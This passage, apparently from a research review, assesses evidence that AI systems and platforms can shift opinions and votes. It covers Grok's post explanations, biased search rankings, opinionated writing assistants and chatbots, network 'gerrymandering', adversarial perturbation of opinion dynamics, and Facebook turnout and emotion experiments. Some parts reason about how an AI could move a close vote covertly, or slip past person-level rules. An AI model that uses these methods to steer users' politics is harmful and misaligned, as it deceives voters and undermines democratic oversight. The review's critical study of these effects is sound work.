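An AI can also influence how people read posts. X, formerly Twitter, has a feature called "Explain this post", in which the Grok model adds three short points of context. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced it using X's published instructions. They ran it five times on each of 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts and had another language model classify the 1,170 claims it produced.

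When a post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post's side and 10% opposed it. When a post was pro-life, most supported the post's side and 4% opposed it. After accounting for repeated measurements of the same posts, the researchers estimated that a claim was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one (95% interval 9 to 38).

They then removed X's four content guidelines one at a time. The tilt came mainly from a guideline to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary" ("based" is slang for being openly yourself, whatever others think). Including it added about 20 points to the difference, and the tilt without it was not statistically significant.

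The guideline doesn't mention abortion, so X may not have intended this effect, in which case a rule against deliberate steering would not cover it. The writing models mostly tilted posts on abortion the other way, which shows how much the direction can depend on design. But the audit covered one topic and posts from 2016, and it measured Grok's claims but didn't test whether they changed any reader's mind.

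### Information gerrymandering

An AI can bias a conversation by choosing whose views each person sees, without changing what anyone says. *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions* (Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues, 2019) tested this on 2,520 people recruited online.

Each game had 24 places, divided equally between a Yellow party and a Purple party. For four minutes, players could change their voting intention while watching a poll of six other players. If a party won more than 60% of the final vote, its members received a payoff of 2 and the others received 0.5. If neither party did, nobody received anything. Players therefore wanted their own party to win but preferred losing to deadlock.

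In the baseline games, every poll showed three players from each party. The researchers then rearranged who saw whom, while keeping everyone equally visible. Suppose all 12 Yellows and six of the Purples see four Yellows and two Purples, and the other six Purples see only Purples. Each player still sees six people and is seen by six. But if everyone starts by supporting their own party, 18 of the 24 see a poll in which Yellow is winning. Purple wastes half its visibility on six people who already agree with it, much as a party wastes votes in a gerrymandered district.

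Stewart and colleagues measure this advantage with an *influence gap*, the difference between the two parties' average scores. If at least half of a player's poll belongs to their own party, their score is that share. Otherwise, it is minus the other party's share. In the example, every Yellow scores 2/3, six Purples score −2/3 and six score 1. The averages are 2/3 for Yellow and 1/6 for Purple, so the gap is 0.5, the same as in the experiment.

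With that gap, the favoured party won 57% of the vote on average (95% interval 53% to 60%), and it won outright more often than its opponent. Adding six bots that always voted for one party gave that party 53%. When both parties had equally one-sided polls, neither gained, but the share of games that avoided deadlock fell from 55% to 15%. When both had bots, every game ended in deadlock.

This is a randomised experiment on people, so it is better evidence of a collective effect than any simulation. A person-level clause would probably have forbidden nothing in it, because the polls reported real voting intentions, apart from the bots', and players knew they were seeing only a sample. The size of the effect may not carry over to elections, though, because the players had no real attachment to Yellow or Purple and were paid to agree. Few voters gain anything by joining the majority. The game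 is closer to choosing a messaging app, where people benefit from using the same one as others.

In simulations of larger networks, Stewart and colleagues found that the arrangement of ties could shift the vote between equal parties by up to 40%, or give a majority to a party half the size of its rival. They also found influence gaps in real networks, including six of eight European parliamentary chambers, where they used joint sponsorship of bills to estimate who influences whom. The gap favoured Republicans among political blogs in 2004 and Democrats in news reading in 2016. These gaps were large enough to move votes by more than 10% in the model, but nobody measured their effect on real votes. *Predicting Voting Outcomes in the Presence of Communities* (2022) extends the influence gap to more than two parties.

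An AI might be able to shift opinion without changing who sees whom. In the *voter model*, people repeatedly copy the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour. *Adversarial attacks on voter model dynamics in complex networks* (2021) describes simulations in which an attacker makes each tie slightly stronger or weaker, depending on the neighbour's opinion. A person whose neighbours are evenly divided then has slightly more than a 50% chance of adopting the opinion the attacker favours. Changes too small to detect easily could distort the overall outcome, and larger and denser networks were more vulnerable. A feed that showed one side's posts a little more often would have a similar effect.

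### An adversary with a limited budget

Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos (2020), in *Adversarial Perturbations of Opinion Dynamics in Networks*, use the Friedkin-Johnsen model to study what an outsider could achieve by making limited changes to people's opinions. Everyone starts with the same opinion, set at 0. The outsider changes people's innate opinions once, for instance with fake news or targeted adverts, and people then spread the effects by influencing each other. The squares of the outsider's changes may add up to at most R².

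If the adversary wants to move opinions as far as possible, the best plan is to move everyone by the same small amount, whatever the shape of the network. Because the effort needed grows with the square of each change, moving one person by 1 takes as much effort as moving 10,000 people by 0.01 each, but the second plan produces 100 times as much movement in total.

This result seems to favour a tiny push on everyone because the budget limits the sum of the squared changes. If the budget instead limits the plain sum of the changes, the best plan is to use all of it on one person. The squared budget may describe an AI better, since an AI can reach another person with almost no extra effort and large changes are more likely to attract attention.

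Conversation also does not amplify a one-time push. If the adversary raises everyone's innate opinion by 0.05, the final average rises by exactly 0.05. The AI in the earlier example had a bias with the same one-time effect, but it shifted the average by 0.095 because it edited every message in every round.

However, Gaitonde and colleagues also consider repeated cycles, in which the opinions people reach by one election become their innate opinions for the next. Under those conditions, the editing AI in the earlier example would raise the average from 0.45 to 0.545 in the first cycle and to 0.62 in the second. Stopping the AI would no longer undo the earlier shifts.

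The paper mainly studies an adversary who wants discord. It measures disagreement by taking each tie, squaring the difference between the two people's final opinions, multiplying by the strength of the tie and adding up the results. The total cannot exceed R²/4 in any network. Consider two people whom an adversary pushes to +1 and −1, so R² = 2. If their tie is weak (0.05, compared with a weight of 1 on their own innate opinion), disagreement is only 0.17, because their opinions stay far apart but the difference is given little weight. If the tie is strong (5), disagreement is again 0.17, because they influence each other back to near-agreement. Disagreement reaches the maximum of 0.5 when the tie has strength 0.5.

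When people listen closely to their neighbours, the best attack pushes two loosely connected communities in opposite directions. A network without such divisions is harder to attack. The attack can be more powerful if people form opinions online but the disagreement that matters is between offline neighbours or colleagues, because online conversations may do little to reconcile them. A defender can make certain people harder to influence, for example through media literacy training, and the paper gives an efficient method for deciding whom to protect.

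An attack of this kind can leave the average opinion unchanged, so a population-level clause based only on who won an election could fail to cover it.

### Which assumptions have been tested on people

Friedkin and Francesco Bullo have described the Friedkin-Johnsen model as the only model of its kind with a sustained series of experiments on people, according to *Countering Election Sway* (2025). *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (Ravazzi, Dabbene and colleagues, 2020) describes one of these experiments, in which thirty groups of four people discussed hypothetical choices, such as whether to put an inheritance into safe or risky investments. Each person first stated how confident they would need to be to take the risk. After 15 minutes of discussion, they gave a new answer and divided a set of chips to show how much each member, including themselves, had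 influenced them. Using the chips as weights, the model predicted the final answers closely.

This supports the idea that people average their starting opinion with other people's opinions, at least in short, polite discussions of questthat few people feel strongly about. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) describes the model as validated for small and medium-sized groups. As Ravazzi and colleagues note, the chip method can't work for large groups or online networks, so researchers have to infer influence from data. That is difficult because when two friends agree, one may have persuaded the other, or they may have become friends because they already agreed.

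The extension to AI relies on further assumptions. It assumes that users accept the AI's edits and that readers respond to an edited post as they would to the writer's own words. It also assumes that nobody reacts against what they hear, since everyone in the model moves towards their neighbours' opinions. Stubbornness and social ties stay fixed, although Tsirtsis and colleagues also tried a version in which stubbornness and use of the AI varied, and the average opinion still moved in the direction of the AI's bias. Their study had no human participants, and they say that measuring the effect would require a large study on a real platform. Experiments on people who write with a biased AI test part of the chain, but not the spread from person to person.

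Some researchers use language-model agents in place of people. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026) had 50 agents running on Llama 3.2 discuss four political topics for ten rounds, with opinions measured on a scale from −2 to +2. Up to ten agents always held the opinion +2, and the others started between −1 and +1. With ten fixed agents, the others moved by 1.5 to 1.9 points on average, while a Friedkin-Johnsen model with a stubbornness of 0.5 predicted about 0.5.

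That comparison exaggerates the influence of the fixed agents. On three of the four topics, the agents moved by 0.7 to 0.8 points even without fixed agents, presumably because Llama 3.2 has its own leanings. Subtracting this drift still leaves more than twice the predicted shift. But the researchers chose the stubbornness of 0.5 without fitting it to the agents, and a lower value would have raised the predicted shift.

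*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) avoids part of this problem by assigning each agent a level of stubbornness. Across four language models, agents assigned more stubbornness behaved more stubbornly, and the groups reproduced familiar patterns such as consensus. Researchers can therefore build agents that follow the classical model, which is useful for simulations but doesn't show whether people follow it. The agents' opinions still drifted slightly after reaching consensus, because putting beliefs into words introduced a small bias.

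## Laboratory experiments on biased rankings and AI assistance

The earlier election example assumed that a biased ranking leads 2 in every 100 undecided voters to switch. Psychologists have measured how people respond to such rankings, mostly using mock search engines. Experiments on AI systems that answer questions or help people write are more recent, and there are fewer of them.

### Five experiments with an imitation Google

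In 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson described the *search engine manipulation effect*, the shift in undecided people's preferences when search results favouring one side rank higher. Their paper reports five randomised experiments on 4,556 people. *America's Digital Shield* (Epstein, 2023), testimony for a US Senate committee, reprints the paper.

Participants read short biographies of the candidates, rated them and said whom they would vote for if they had to vote that day. They then had up to 15 minutes to look for more information with Kadoodle, a mock search engine resembling Google. It listed 30 real search results, six to a page, which linked to copies of real web pages. Afterwards participants answered the same questions. Everyone in an experiment had the same 30 results, and only the order differed between groups. One group saw the results most favourable to candidate A first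 and those most favourable to B last, and another group saw the reverse. In the first four experiments, a control group saw a list that alternated between results favouring A and results favouring B.

The first three experiments took place in San Diego, with 102 people each. They used the 2010 Australian election between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, because hardly any participants knew either politician. The fourth repeated the third online with 2,100 people from all 50 US states. The fifth recruited 2,150 undecided voters in India during the 2014 national election, and each of its lists favoured Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi.

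In Epstein and Robertson's first experiment, 25% of those who saw a biased list showed signs of noticing the bias. In the second, they tried to hide it by swapping the fourth result with one near the end of the list, so that the first page included one article for the other side, and 15% noticed. When they swapped the third result instead, nobody noticed. The larger online experiment used the same swap, and 8.6% noticed.

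These figures probably understate how many people noticed the bias. The researchers asked only whether anything about the rankings had "bothered" people, and then looked for words such as "biased" in the answers. Someone who noticed the bias and didn't mind would count as unaware. Noticing the bias also didn't visibly protect people from it. In the online experiment, the favoured candidate's support grew by 45% among the 120 people who noticed and by 36% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

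### What "20% or more" measures

According to the paper's summary, biased rankings can shift undecided voters' preferences "by 20% or more". This figure is a measure that Epstein and Robertson call *vote manipulation power*, or VMP:

VMP = (*x*′ − *x*) / *x*.

Here *x* is the number of people in the biased groups who chose the favoured candidate before searching, and *x*′ is the number who chose that candidate afterwards. VMP is therefore the growth in a candidate's support among undecided participants. It is not the share of participants who changed their minds, let alone a share of the electorate.

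| Experiment | People shown a biased list | Chose the favoured candidate before | After | VMP | Net gain per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no disguise | 68 | 31 | 46 | 48.4% | 22 |
| San Diego, light disguise | 68 | 30 | 49 | 63.3% | 28 |
| San Diego, stronger disguise | 68 | 30 | 41 | 36.7% | 16 |
| US, online | 1,400 | 701 | 961 | 37.1% | 19 |
| India | 2,150 | 728 | 805 | 10.6% | 3.6 |

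VMP also depends on how popular a candidate is to begin with. In the first San Diego experiment, the list favouring Gillard raised her support from 8 people to 22, an increase of 175%. The list favouring Abbott raised his from 23 to 24, or 4%. The combined VMP was 48%, far from the figure for either group.

Comparing randomised groups avoids this problem. In the online US experiment, 70% of those who saw the list favouring Gillard chose her afterwards, compared with 54% of those who saw the alternating list and 33% of those who saw the list favouring Abbott. With 700 people in each group, this is strong evidence that the order of 30 search results can change which of two unfamiliar politicians people prefer.

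The effect in India was much smaller. Modi's support rose from 57% to 61% among people whose list favoured him and fell by about 2.5 points in each of the other groups. Partway through, a local consultant helped improve the lists. VMP rose from 9.5% to 12.3% afterwards, but that difference could also be due to chance.

India's VMP of 10.6% is below the "20% or more" in the summary. Epstein and Robertson raise it to 19.8% by leaving out 56 people with "oppositional responses". The counts are consistent with 133 people switching to the favoured candidate and 56 switching away, a net gain of 77. Without those 56 people, the favoured candidates start with 672 supporters and gain 133, an increase of 19.8%. Epstein and Robertson argue that a search engine could avoid showing biased lists to people who react against them. But some people switch in each direction for reasons unrelated to the list,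 and leaving out only those who switched away counts every switch toward the favoured candidate as an effect of the list. The search engine would also have to know in advance who would react against it.

The paper's highest figure, 80%, is for moderate Republicans, one of many small groups that the researchers compared. A later article from Epstein's institute, *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, describes the 2015 result as shifting the preferences of between 20% and 80% of undecided voters. The largest net gain in any of the five experiments was 28 people in 100, but many readers would take this description to mean that up to 80% of undecided voters changed sides.

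### The margin a search engine could control

Epstein and Robertson use VMP to estimate the largest winning margin that a biased search engine could overturn. Let *i* be the share of voters who use the internet and *u* the share of those who are undecided. In a two-way race, about half of these undecided voters already lean towards the favoured candidate, so the list gains the candidate *i* × *u* × ½ × VMP of the electorate. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so the controllable margin is

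W = *i* × *u* × VMP.

Suppose 80% of voters use the internet, 10% of those are undecided and VMP is 25%. The search engine can influence 8% of the electorate, half of whom already support the candidate its rankings favour. Increasing that 4% by a quarter moves 1% of the electorate from the other candidate to this one, which changes the margin by 2 percentage points.

For three candidates, the paper puts W at between 75% and 100% of the two-way figure. But this assumes that half of undecided voters lean towards the favoured candidate. If they split evenly three ways, only a third do, and the lower limit is 50%. With that correction and India's VMP, a search engine with the same reach could change a margin by about 0.4 points.

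The formula also assumes that every undecided internet user behaves like a participant who has just spent several minutes reading about the candidates, but many undecided voters never search for the candidates.

### Familiar candidates, other topics and repeated searches

The US and Indian experiments differed most obviously in how well people knew the candidates. On a scale from 1 to 10, Americans in the online experiment rated their familiarity with the Australian candidates at 1.9 on average, while the Indian voters gave their own three candidates between 7.7 and 8.5.

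*The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* (Epstein, Newland and Tang, 2025) reports another such experiment, from May 2016, in which Americans undecided between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump saw biased search results. Their familiarity with both candidates averaged about 8. After a single search, VMP was 11.5%, a net gain of about 6 people in 100, which is much closer to the Indian result than to the Australian one. Judging by these two experiments, studies of unknown candidates overstate the effect of a biased ranking in a well-publicised race by a factor of three to five.

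But people also vote on many things they know little about, such as judges, local offices and airports. For these, the larger figures may be a better guide. *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) reports three experiments, also from 2016, on people without strong opinions about the topic. Support for the favoured view grew by 25.0% on whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, by 30.9% on fracking and by 17.8% on whether people are born gay or choose to be. The net gains were roughly 10 to 15 people in 100. Between 29% and 50% of people noticed the bias, which the researchers had not disguised.

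The 2025 study mainly examines repetition. A second set of participants made three searches about Clinton and Trump, all biased in the same direction, with some new pages each time. VMP rose from 14.3% after the first search to 20.2% after the second and 22.6% after the third, which correspond to net gains of about 12, 17 and 19 people out of 176. Epstein and colleagues conclude that single-search experiments may have underestimated the effect of biased results in real life.

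The evidence for this is mixed. Participants also placed themselves on an 11-point scale between the candidates. The three searches moved people towards the favoured candidate by 0.40, 0.58 and 0.60 points, while those who searched only once moved by 0.62. Repetition may therefore have turned weak preferences into choices without moving people any further than a single search did. The study was not preregistered, meaning that the researchers had not published their analysis plan beforehand.

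The same article reports much larger effects with imitations of Twitter and Amazon's Alexa, with VMPs of 69.1% and 98.6% after three rounds. However, the Twitter experiment went back to using unfamiliar Australian politicians, and it influenced people with negative news alerts. In the article's example, the same alert named one candidate for one group and the opponent for the other, so at least one version was presumably false, which most person-level clauses would forbid.

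### Order or exposure

Researchers outside Epstein's group have asked why the effect occurs. People may give more weight to whatever comes first, or they may adopt the view they see most often, in which case a biased list works by leading them to read more of one side. Epstein's experiments can't separate these explanations, because people spent most of their time on the first page, where the six results contained almost nothing for the other side.

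In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of search result order in a preregistered experiment. They recruited people with mild opinions on five topics, such as whether zoos should exist, and showed them a single page of ten results that was balanced overall. Some people saw a strongly biased order and others a less biased one. Most participants changed their attitudes after reading, but the order made no difference. An unplanned analysis suggested that people moved towards the view held by most of the articles they opened.

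This is evidence against the airport scheme working, because its list also has ten articles, five on each side. But the experiment can't rule the scheme out, since the scheme needs to change only one vote in 500. Detecting such a small effect reliably in a simple comparison would take about a million people in each group. An AI would get a more dependable effect by showing three articles at a time, or by spreading thirty over several pages. The ranking would then largely decide which articles people read, since hardly anyone would see an article on the fifth page.

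Epstein and Li cite 15 works as partial or full replications of the original effect, eight of them by Epstein and co-authors. The other seven include the experiment by Draws and colleagues, in which order had no effect, and a study of vaccination that tested warnings on a balanced, randomly ordered set of results. Draws and colleagues cite independent experiments, including some on medical treatments, in which biased results changed people's views, but in all of these, most results on the first page favored one view. Several groups have found good evidence that a one-sided first page changes opinions, but there is much less evidence that order alone does.

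People also differ in how they respond. In *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (2024), participants made three searches on a debated topic. The biased results swayed some of them, while others chose articles that agreed with what they already thought.

Trust in the search engine may matter too. Most searches are for simple facts, and the correct answer is usually at the top, so people may learn to trust the top result on other questions. Epstein, Michael Lothringer and Vanessa Zankich tested this on 551 US voters, in an article included in the Senate testimony. Participants first looked up five facts. For one group, the answer was always in the first result. For the other, it could be anywhere except the first two. Participants then researched political candidates, and a biased list shifted preferences by 34.6% in the first group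 and 17.1% in the second.

The comparison is flawed because it includes only the 355 people who answered all five questions correctly. Getting them all right was harder when the answers were further down, so the second group may have been more careful readers. If the explanation is right, though, a guardian AI would have unusually strong influence over open questions, because it would get facts right even more reliably than a search engine.

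### Warnings and balanced lists

Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, tested ways to weaken the effect. They recruited 3,600 people in 39 countries, though 86% were from the US, in the days before the 2015 British election. The search rankings favoured either David Cameron or Ed Miliband. Without a warning, VMP was 39.0%, close to the 37.1% in the earlier online experiment.

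Another 1,200 participants saw a banner above the results. When the list was biased, the banner identified the candidate the ranking favoured, and VMP fell to 22.1%. For a further 1,200, the researchers labelled each result with the candidate it favoured, and VMP fell to 13.8%. If the groups started out evenly divided, the net gain was about 20 people in 100 without a warning, 11 with the banner and 7 with the labels. The labels also led people to open more of the lower results, especially from the sixteenth onwards, where the list began to favour the other candidate.

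With a notice like this, the airport scheme would no longer be hidden influence. But in this experiment, the banner left more than half the effect in place, and labels on every result left about a third. Disclosure reduces the effect, but an AI that disclosed its bias could still move a close vote.

Only 21.5% of people who saw the banner, and 23.4% of those who also saw the labels, mentioned the bias when the researchers asked whether anything had bothered them. Either most people ignored a prominent warning, or they read it and were not bothered. If they were not bothered, the low rates of awareness in the other experiments are a poor measure of how many people noticed the bias.

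Lists that alternated between the candidates removed the effect, which is almost true by definition because such a list favours neither candidate. Opinions can still shift, however. In the online experiment with the Australian candidates, the alternating list raised Gillard's support from 333 to 377 of 700 people, perhaps because the articles in her favour were more convincing.

Alternating results would also spoil most searches. Someone looking for the best burn treatment does not want every second result to recommend a bad one. Epstein and Li accept that equal time would make ordinary search results worthless, but suggest that election candidates might be an exception.

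### From the laboratory to a real vote

Critics point out that real voters also see adverts, watch the news and talk to friends, all of which might outweigh a biased list. Kadoodle's users could read only a closed set of pages, and they answered the final questions straight after reading. Epstein replies that candidates can answer one another's adverts but can't correct a dominant search engine's rankings. That is true, but a candidate can still reach the same voters in other ways. The Indian experiment partly meets the objection because its participants were in the middle of a real campaign, though its effect was also the smallest.

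The experiments also do not show how long the effect lasts. Epstein and Robertson acknowledge that it might be temporary, and Epstein and Li did not measure long-term effects. An AI could compensate for any fading by keeping its list biased until polling day, but predicting the result would still require knowing how quickly the effect fades.

Participants may also have felt that they were supposed to change their answer, because they were asked the same hypothetical question twice within about a quarter of an hour, with a research task in between. This can't explain the main result, because groups with opposite lists had the same task and moved in opposite directions. But saying one would vote for Gillard is much easier than voting for her, especially for someone who can't vote in Australia.

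Experiments on open persuasion suggest that stated opinions can be a poor guide to behaviour. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to British adults about real petitions. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. However, the models and strategies that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most, and the two effects were practically uncorrelated. The conversations mainly changed the attitudes of people who disagreed with the petition and the behaviour of people who already agreed with it.

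This weakens the arguments on both sides of the debate over search results. A list of results that changes stated preferences may change few votes. A list or reminder could also bring out more of one side's supporters without changing anyone's opinion, and experiments that ask only about preferences between candidates would not detect this effect.

The mock search engine's results also differed from those of real ones. *Bias or Balance?* (Schultheiß, Niemann and Lewandowski, 2026) collected the top ten Google and Bing results for 38 political questions before the 2024 European election in Germany. Student raters judged most of the pages neutral, though they often disagreed with one another. Showing people a first page on which every article supports the same candidate therefore tests what a search engine could do if someone wanted it to, which is more relevant to a guardian AI than what search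 engines show now.

### AI answers and AI search

An AI assistant often gives one answer where a search engine gives a list, so the assistant may omit opposing views entirely. If people mainly adopt the view they see most often, as the experiment by Draws and colleagues suggests, a biased answer could influence them more than a biased ranking.

Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, tested biased search results with and without a box above them that gave a biased answer. The VMP was 44.1% without the box and 48.7% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. But people who saw the box opened 21% fewer results, so even if the answer persuaded nobody further, they saw fewer pages that might have corrected it.

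According to the 2025 article on repeated exposure, the same study also tested an imitation of Alexa. VMP was 43.8% after one biased answer and 65.8% after six, while the share of people who suspected bias rose from 4.9% to 40.7%. People may therefore notice when an assistant always favours one side, at least if they ask it several questions in a row. The bias would presumably be harder to notice if the answers were spread over months or if only some of them favoured one side.

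In August 2026, *AI-Supported Information Seeking* reported a preregistered experiment on ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates by preference. Participants used an AI search tool that gave them information for or against the system, in a neutral or highly flattering tone. The slant of the information strongly affected their attitudes to ranked-choice voting. Flattery had a smaller, separate effect, even though it adds no information about voting systems.

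People who had encountered ranked-choice voting before were less affected by both, which fits the difference between familiar and unfamiliar candidates. People who assume machines are objective were more susceptible to the biased information. Those who already trusted AI were less susceptible, which is harder to explain.

A clause that relies on complaints may not work against the flattering version, because many people like a friendly assistant and may not want to report the feature that influences them.

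### Writing assistants and biased chatbots

An AI can also influence people while it helps them express their own views. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, which the researchers had set up to argue for one side. Independent readers found that these people's posts leaned towards the assistant's side, and their own opinions leaned the same way in a survey afterwards.

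The second finding is more important here because the writers' own views shifted, which suggests that an assistant could influence both writers and their readers. The post-polishing tools discussed earlier can change what others read without changing what the writer believes. The writers' views may have shifted in this experiment because people come to believe what they have just written, even if a machine supplied some of the words.

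Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues later ran two preregistered experiments in which 2,582 people in total wrote about several social issues. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants did not realise the suggestions were biased or had influenced them. Telling people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect. Warnings worked better for search results, perhaps because readers who know a list is biased can scroll down to results that support the other side, while people using a writing assistant see only its next suggestion.

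Chatbots can have a similar influence in conversation. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Jillian Fisher and colleagues had Democrats and Republicans talk freely with a liberal, conservative or neutral model while forming opinions on political topics and dividing up a city budget. Participants who talked with a biased model moved towards its side, even when that side was opposed to their own party. The effect was slightly weaker among participants who knew more about AI.

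These conversations are closer to ordinary persuasion than word suggestions are, because participants could see the model's arguments and answer them. A person-level clause would be harder to apply to the writing assistant, because the assistant's suggestions need not be false, the user can reject each one, and many people already use a similar tool, without a slant, when they write email.

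## Field experiments on voting and political attitudes

A field experiment changes what people see on a service they already use. Some use official records to check who voted, which avoids a weakness of laboratory studies that rely on what people say they would do. The largest experiments tried to raise turnout without favoring a candidate.

### Facebook's election-day message

*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment on Facebook on 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections. Facebook randomly assigned adult Americans who logged in that day to three groups. About 60 million users saw a message at the top of their feed with an encouragement to vote, a link to their polling place, an "I Voted" button, a count of the people who had clicked it, and pictures of up to six friends who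 had done so. Another 611,000 saw the same message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message.

The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the message with pictures than among people who saw no message, or about one extra voter for every 256 recipients. Without the pictures, the message made no measurable difference, so seeing friends who had voted probably mattered more than the reminder itself.

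Bond and colleagues estimate that the message directly produced about 60,000 votes. This is lower than 0.39% of 60 million, or 234,000, because they counted only users they could match to a voting record, which assumes that the message had no effect on users they couldn't match. They then scaled up from the states whose records they had to the whole country. The 0.39-point effect has a standard error of 0.17 points, so the same method gives a range of about 10,000 to 110,000 votes.

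The message also seems to have affected people's friends. The average user had 149 Facebook friends. The researchers classed about ten of them as close because they interacted often with the user on the site. For each close friend who saw the message with pictures, a person's chance of voting rose by 0.22 percentage points. Other friends had no detectable effect on voting. Bond and colleagues estimate that close friends added 280,000 votes, for a total of 340,000, or 0.14% of the voting-age population.

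This larger figure is less certain. When the researchers randomly reshuffled who had received the message, chance alone often produced effects of up to 0.17 points per close friend, close to the 0.22 they observed. The effect is also too large to come only from friends who voted because of the message. Seeing the message raised a friend's turnout by just 0.39 points, so each such friend would have had to raise someone else's chance of voting by more than 50 points. If the estimate is right, much of the influence must have come from people who would have voted anyway and let their friends know. This is possible, since a fifth of recipients clicked the "I Voted" button.

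### The 2012 repeat

*Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar experiment that Facebook ran on the day of the 2012 presidential election. This time the researchers tested the banner at the top of the page separately from the posts further down that reported which friends had voted. Facebook assigned 96% of users to receive both, 1% to receive neither and the rest to receive only one.

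Among 15 million users matched to voting records, turnout was 74.08% in the group assigned to both the banner and the feed posts, and 73.91% in the group assigned to neither. That difference could be due to chance. Adjusting for whether each person had voted in 2010 gives a more precise estimate of 0.24 percentage points (95% interval 0.03 to 0.44). Each close friend assigned to the banner raised a person's chance of voting by another 0.10 points, while the feed posts had no detectable effect on friends. The estimated total was 270,000 additional votes, of which 90,000 came from direct effects.

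Jones and colleagues had reason to expect a weaker effect in 2012 than in 2010, because a presidential race attracts far more campaigning and fewer people are left to mobilise. The estimated effect per person was lower, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the 2012 figure includes people who never logged in on election day. The estimated number of votes produced directly still rose from 60,000 to 90,000, because Facebook had many more users.

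Both effects are small compared with the one in the earlier election example, where 2 in 100 undecided voters switched sides. An extra vote also changes the margin half as much as a switched one. Even if every extra vote had gone to the same candidate, the Facebook messages could have changed a margin by at most about a tenth as much per person reached as the ordering did in that example.

### Reminding only one side

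Because Facebook chose the recipients at random, the extra voters probably came from both parties, and most of their votes would have cancelled out. In The New Republic's *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out* (2014), the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain imagined a partisan version, in which Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, favours one candidate in a close race. The pages that users "like" reveal much about their politics, so in this scenario Facebook shows the reminder only to people who share Zuckerberg's views.

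At the 2010 experiment's rate of 0.39 extra votes per 100 reminders, roughly 138,000 reminders to Al Gore's supporters would have cancelled George W. Bush's 537-vote lead in Florida in 2000. If Facebook guessed people's politics correctly only 80% of the time, every 100 reminders would reach 80 Gore supporters and 20 Bush supporters, and the number needed would rise to about 230,000. Recipients' close friends could add to the effect if they mostly share the recipients' politics. Nobody has published a partisan version of the experiment, so these figures assume that the message works equally well on either candidate's supporters.

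This is the selective service described at the start, in which every recipient gets a true and harmless message, but here the effect has been measured. Zittrain points out that the people with the most reason to complain are those who were not shown the reminder, and they may never learn it existed.

The scheme deprives half the voters of a useful service if Facebook would otherwise have reminded everyone, but takes nothing away from any individual if it would have reminded nobody. An inspector applying a person-level clause would need to know which comparison to use, and even then would find only a missing reminder, which is hard to describe as manipulation.

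Zittrain calls this *digital gerrymandering*, meaning that a site distributes information to serve its own ideological agenda. He thought the main safeguard was sites' fear that outraged users would leave. That may work when everyone sees the same thing, as when Google blacked out its home-page logo in January 2012 to protest an anti-piracy bill. It may work less well for personalised feeds, because users have no standard version to compare theirs with.

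Even so, Zittrain opposed a new law because he thought the US constitution rightly protects a company's freedom to choose what it displays. He preferred to encourage companies to become "information fiduciaries", with duties to their users like those of doctors and lawyers. These companies would promise, among other things, not to personalise content to suit their own ideological goals.

Vote reminders have remained common. *What would happen if twitter sent consequential messages* (2023) includes screenshots of them from Facebook and Instagram in January 2021, Google's home page before the 2020 presidential election, and Twitter in 2022. A screenshot shows only that one user saw a reminder, so investigators would need to know who else saw it to find out whether a platform favoured one side.

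### A very small effect on what people write

For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed the emotional content of people's feeds in an experiment on 689,003 users (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014). Some users saw fewer of their friends' positive posts, meaning posts with at least one positive word, and others saw fewer negative posts. Each time a user loaded the feed, each targeted post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, though it remained on the friend's own page. In the control groups, Facebook left out a similar number of posts at random.

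For every 1,000 words they wrote, people who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word and 0.4 more negative words. People who saw fewer negative posts used 0.7 fewer negative words and 0.6 more positive ones. These effects, at 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations, were tiny compared with the usual differences between people and were detectable only because the experiment was so large.

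Kramer and colleagues argue that small effects matter at Facebook's scale, since even 0.001 standard deviations would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. Their arithmetic may be correct, but a large total doesn't make an effect important. A few hundred extra votes can decide a close election, but slightly gloomier posts don't add up to a comparable outcome, and the change is still about one word in 1,000 however many people write.

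It is also unclear how well the experiment measured feelings, because people may match the tone of the posts they see without feeling any different. Kramer and colleagues reply that simple copying can't explain why people who saw fewer negative posts also wrote more positive words.

The experiment became controversial mainly because Facebook had not asked users whether they wanted to take part. The researchers treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014), the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, defended the decision to publish but wrote that the study may not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and the right to opt out. According to *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)* (2026), no major platform is known to have admitted to a similar manipulation since. The later feed experiments described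 below recruited people who agreed to take part. Asking for consent is fairer to users, but it usually means smaller samples, which can't detect effects this small.

### Switching off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram

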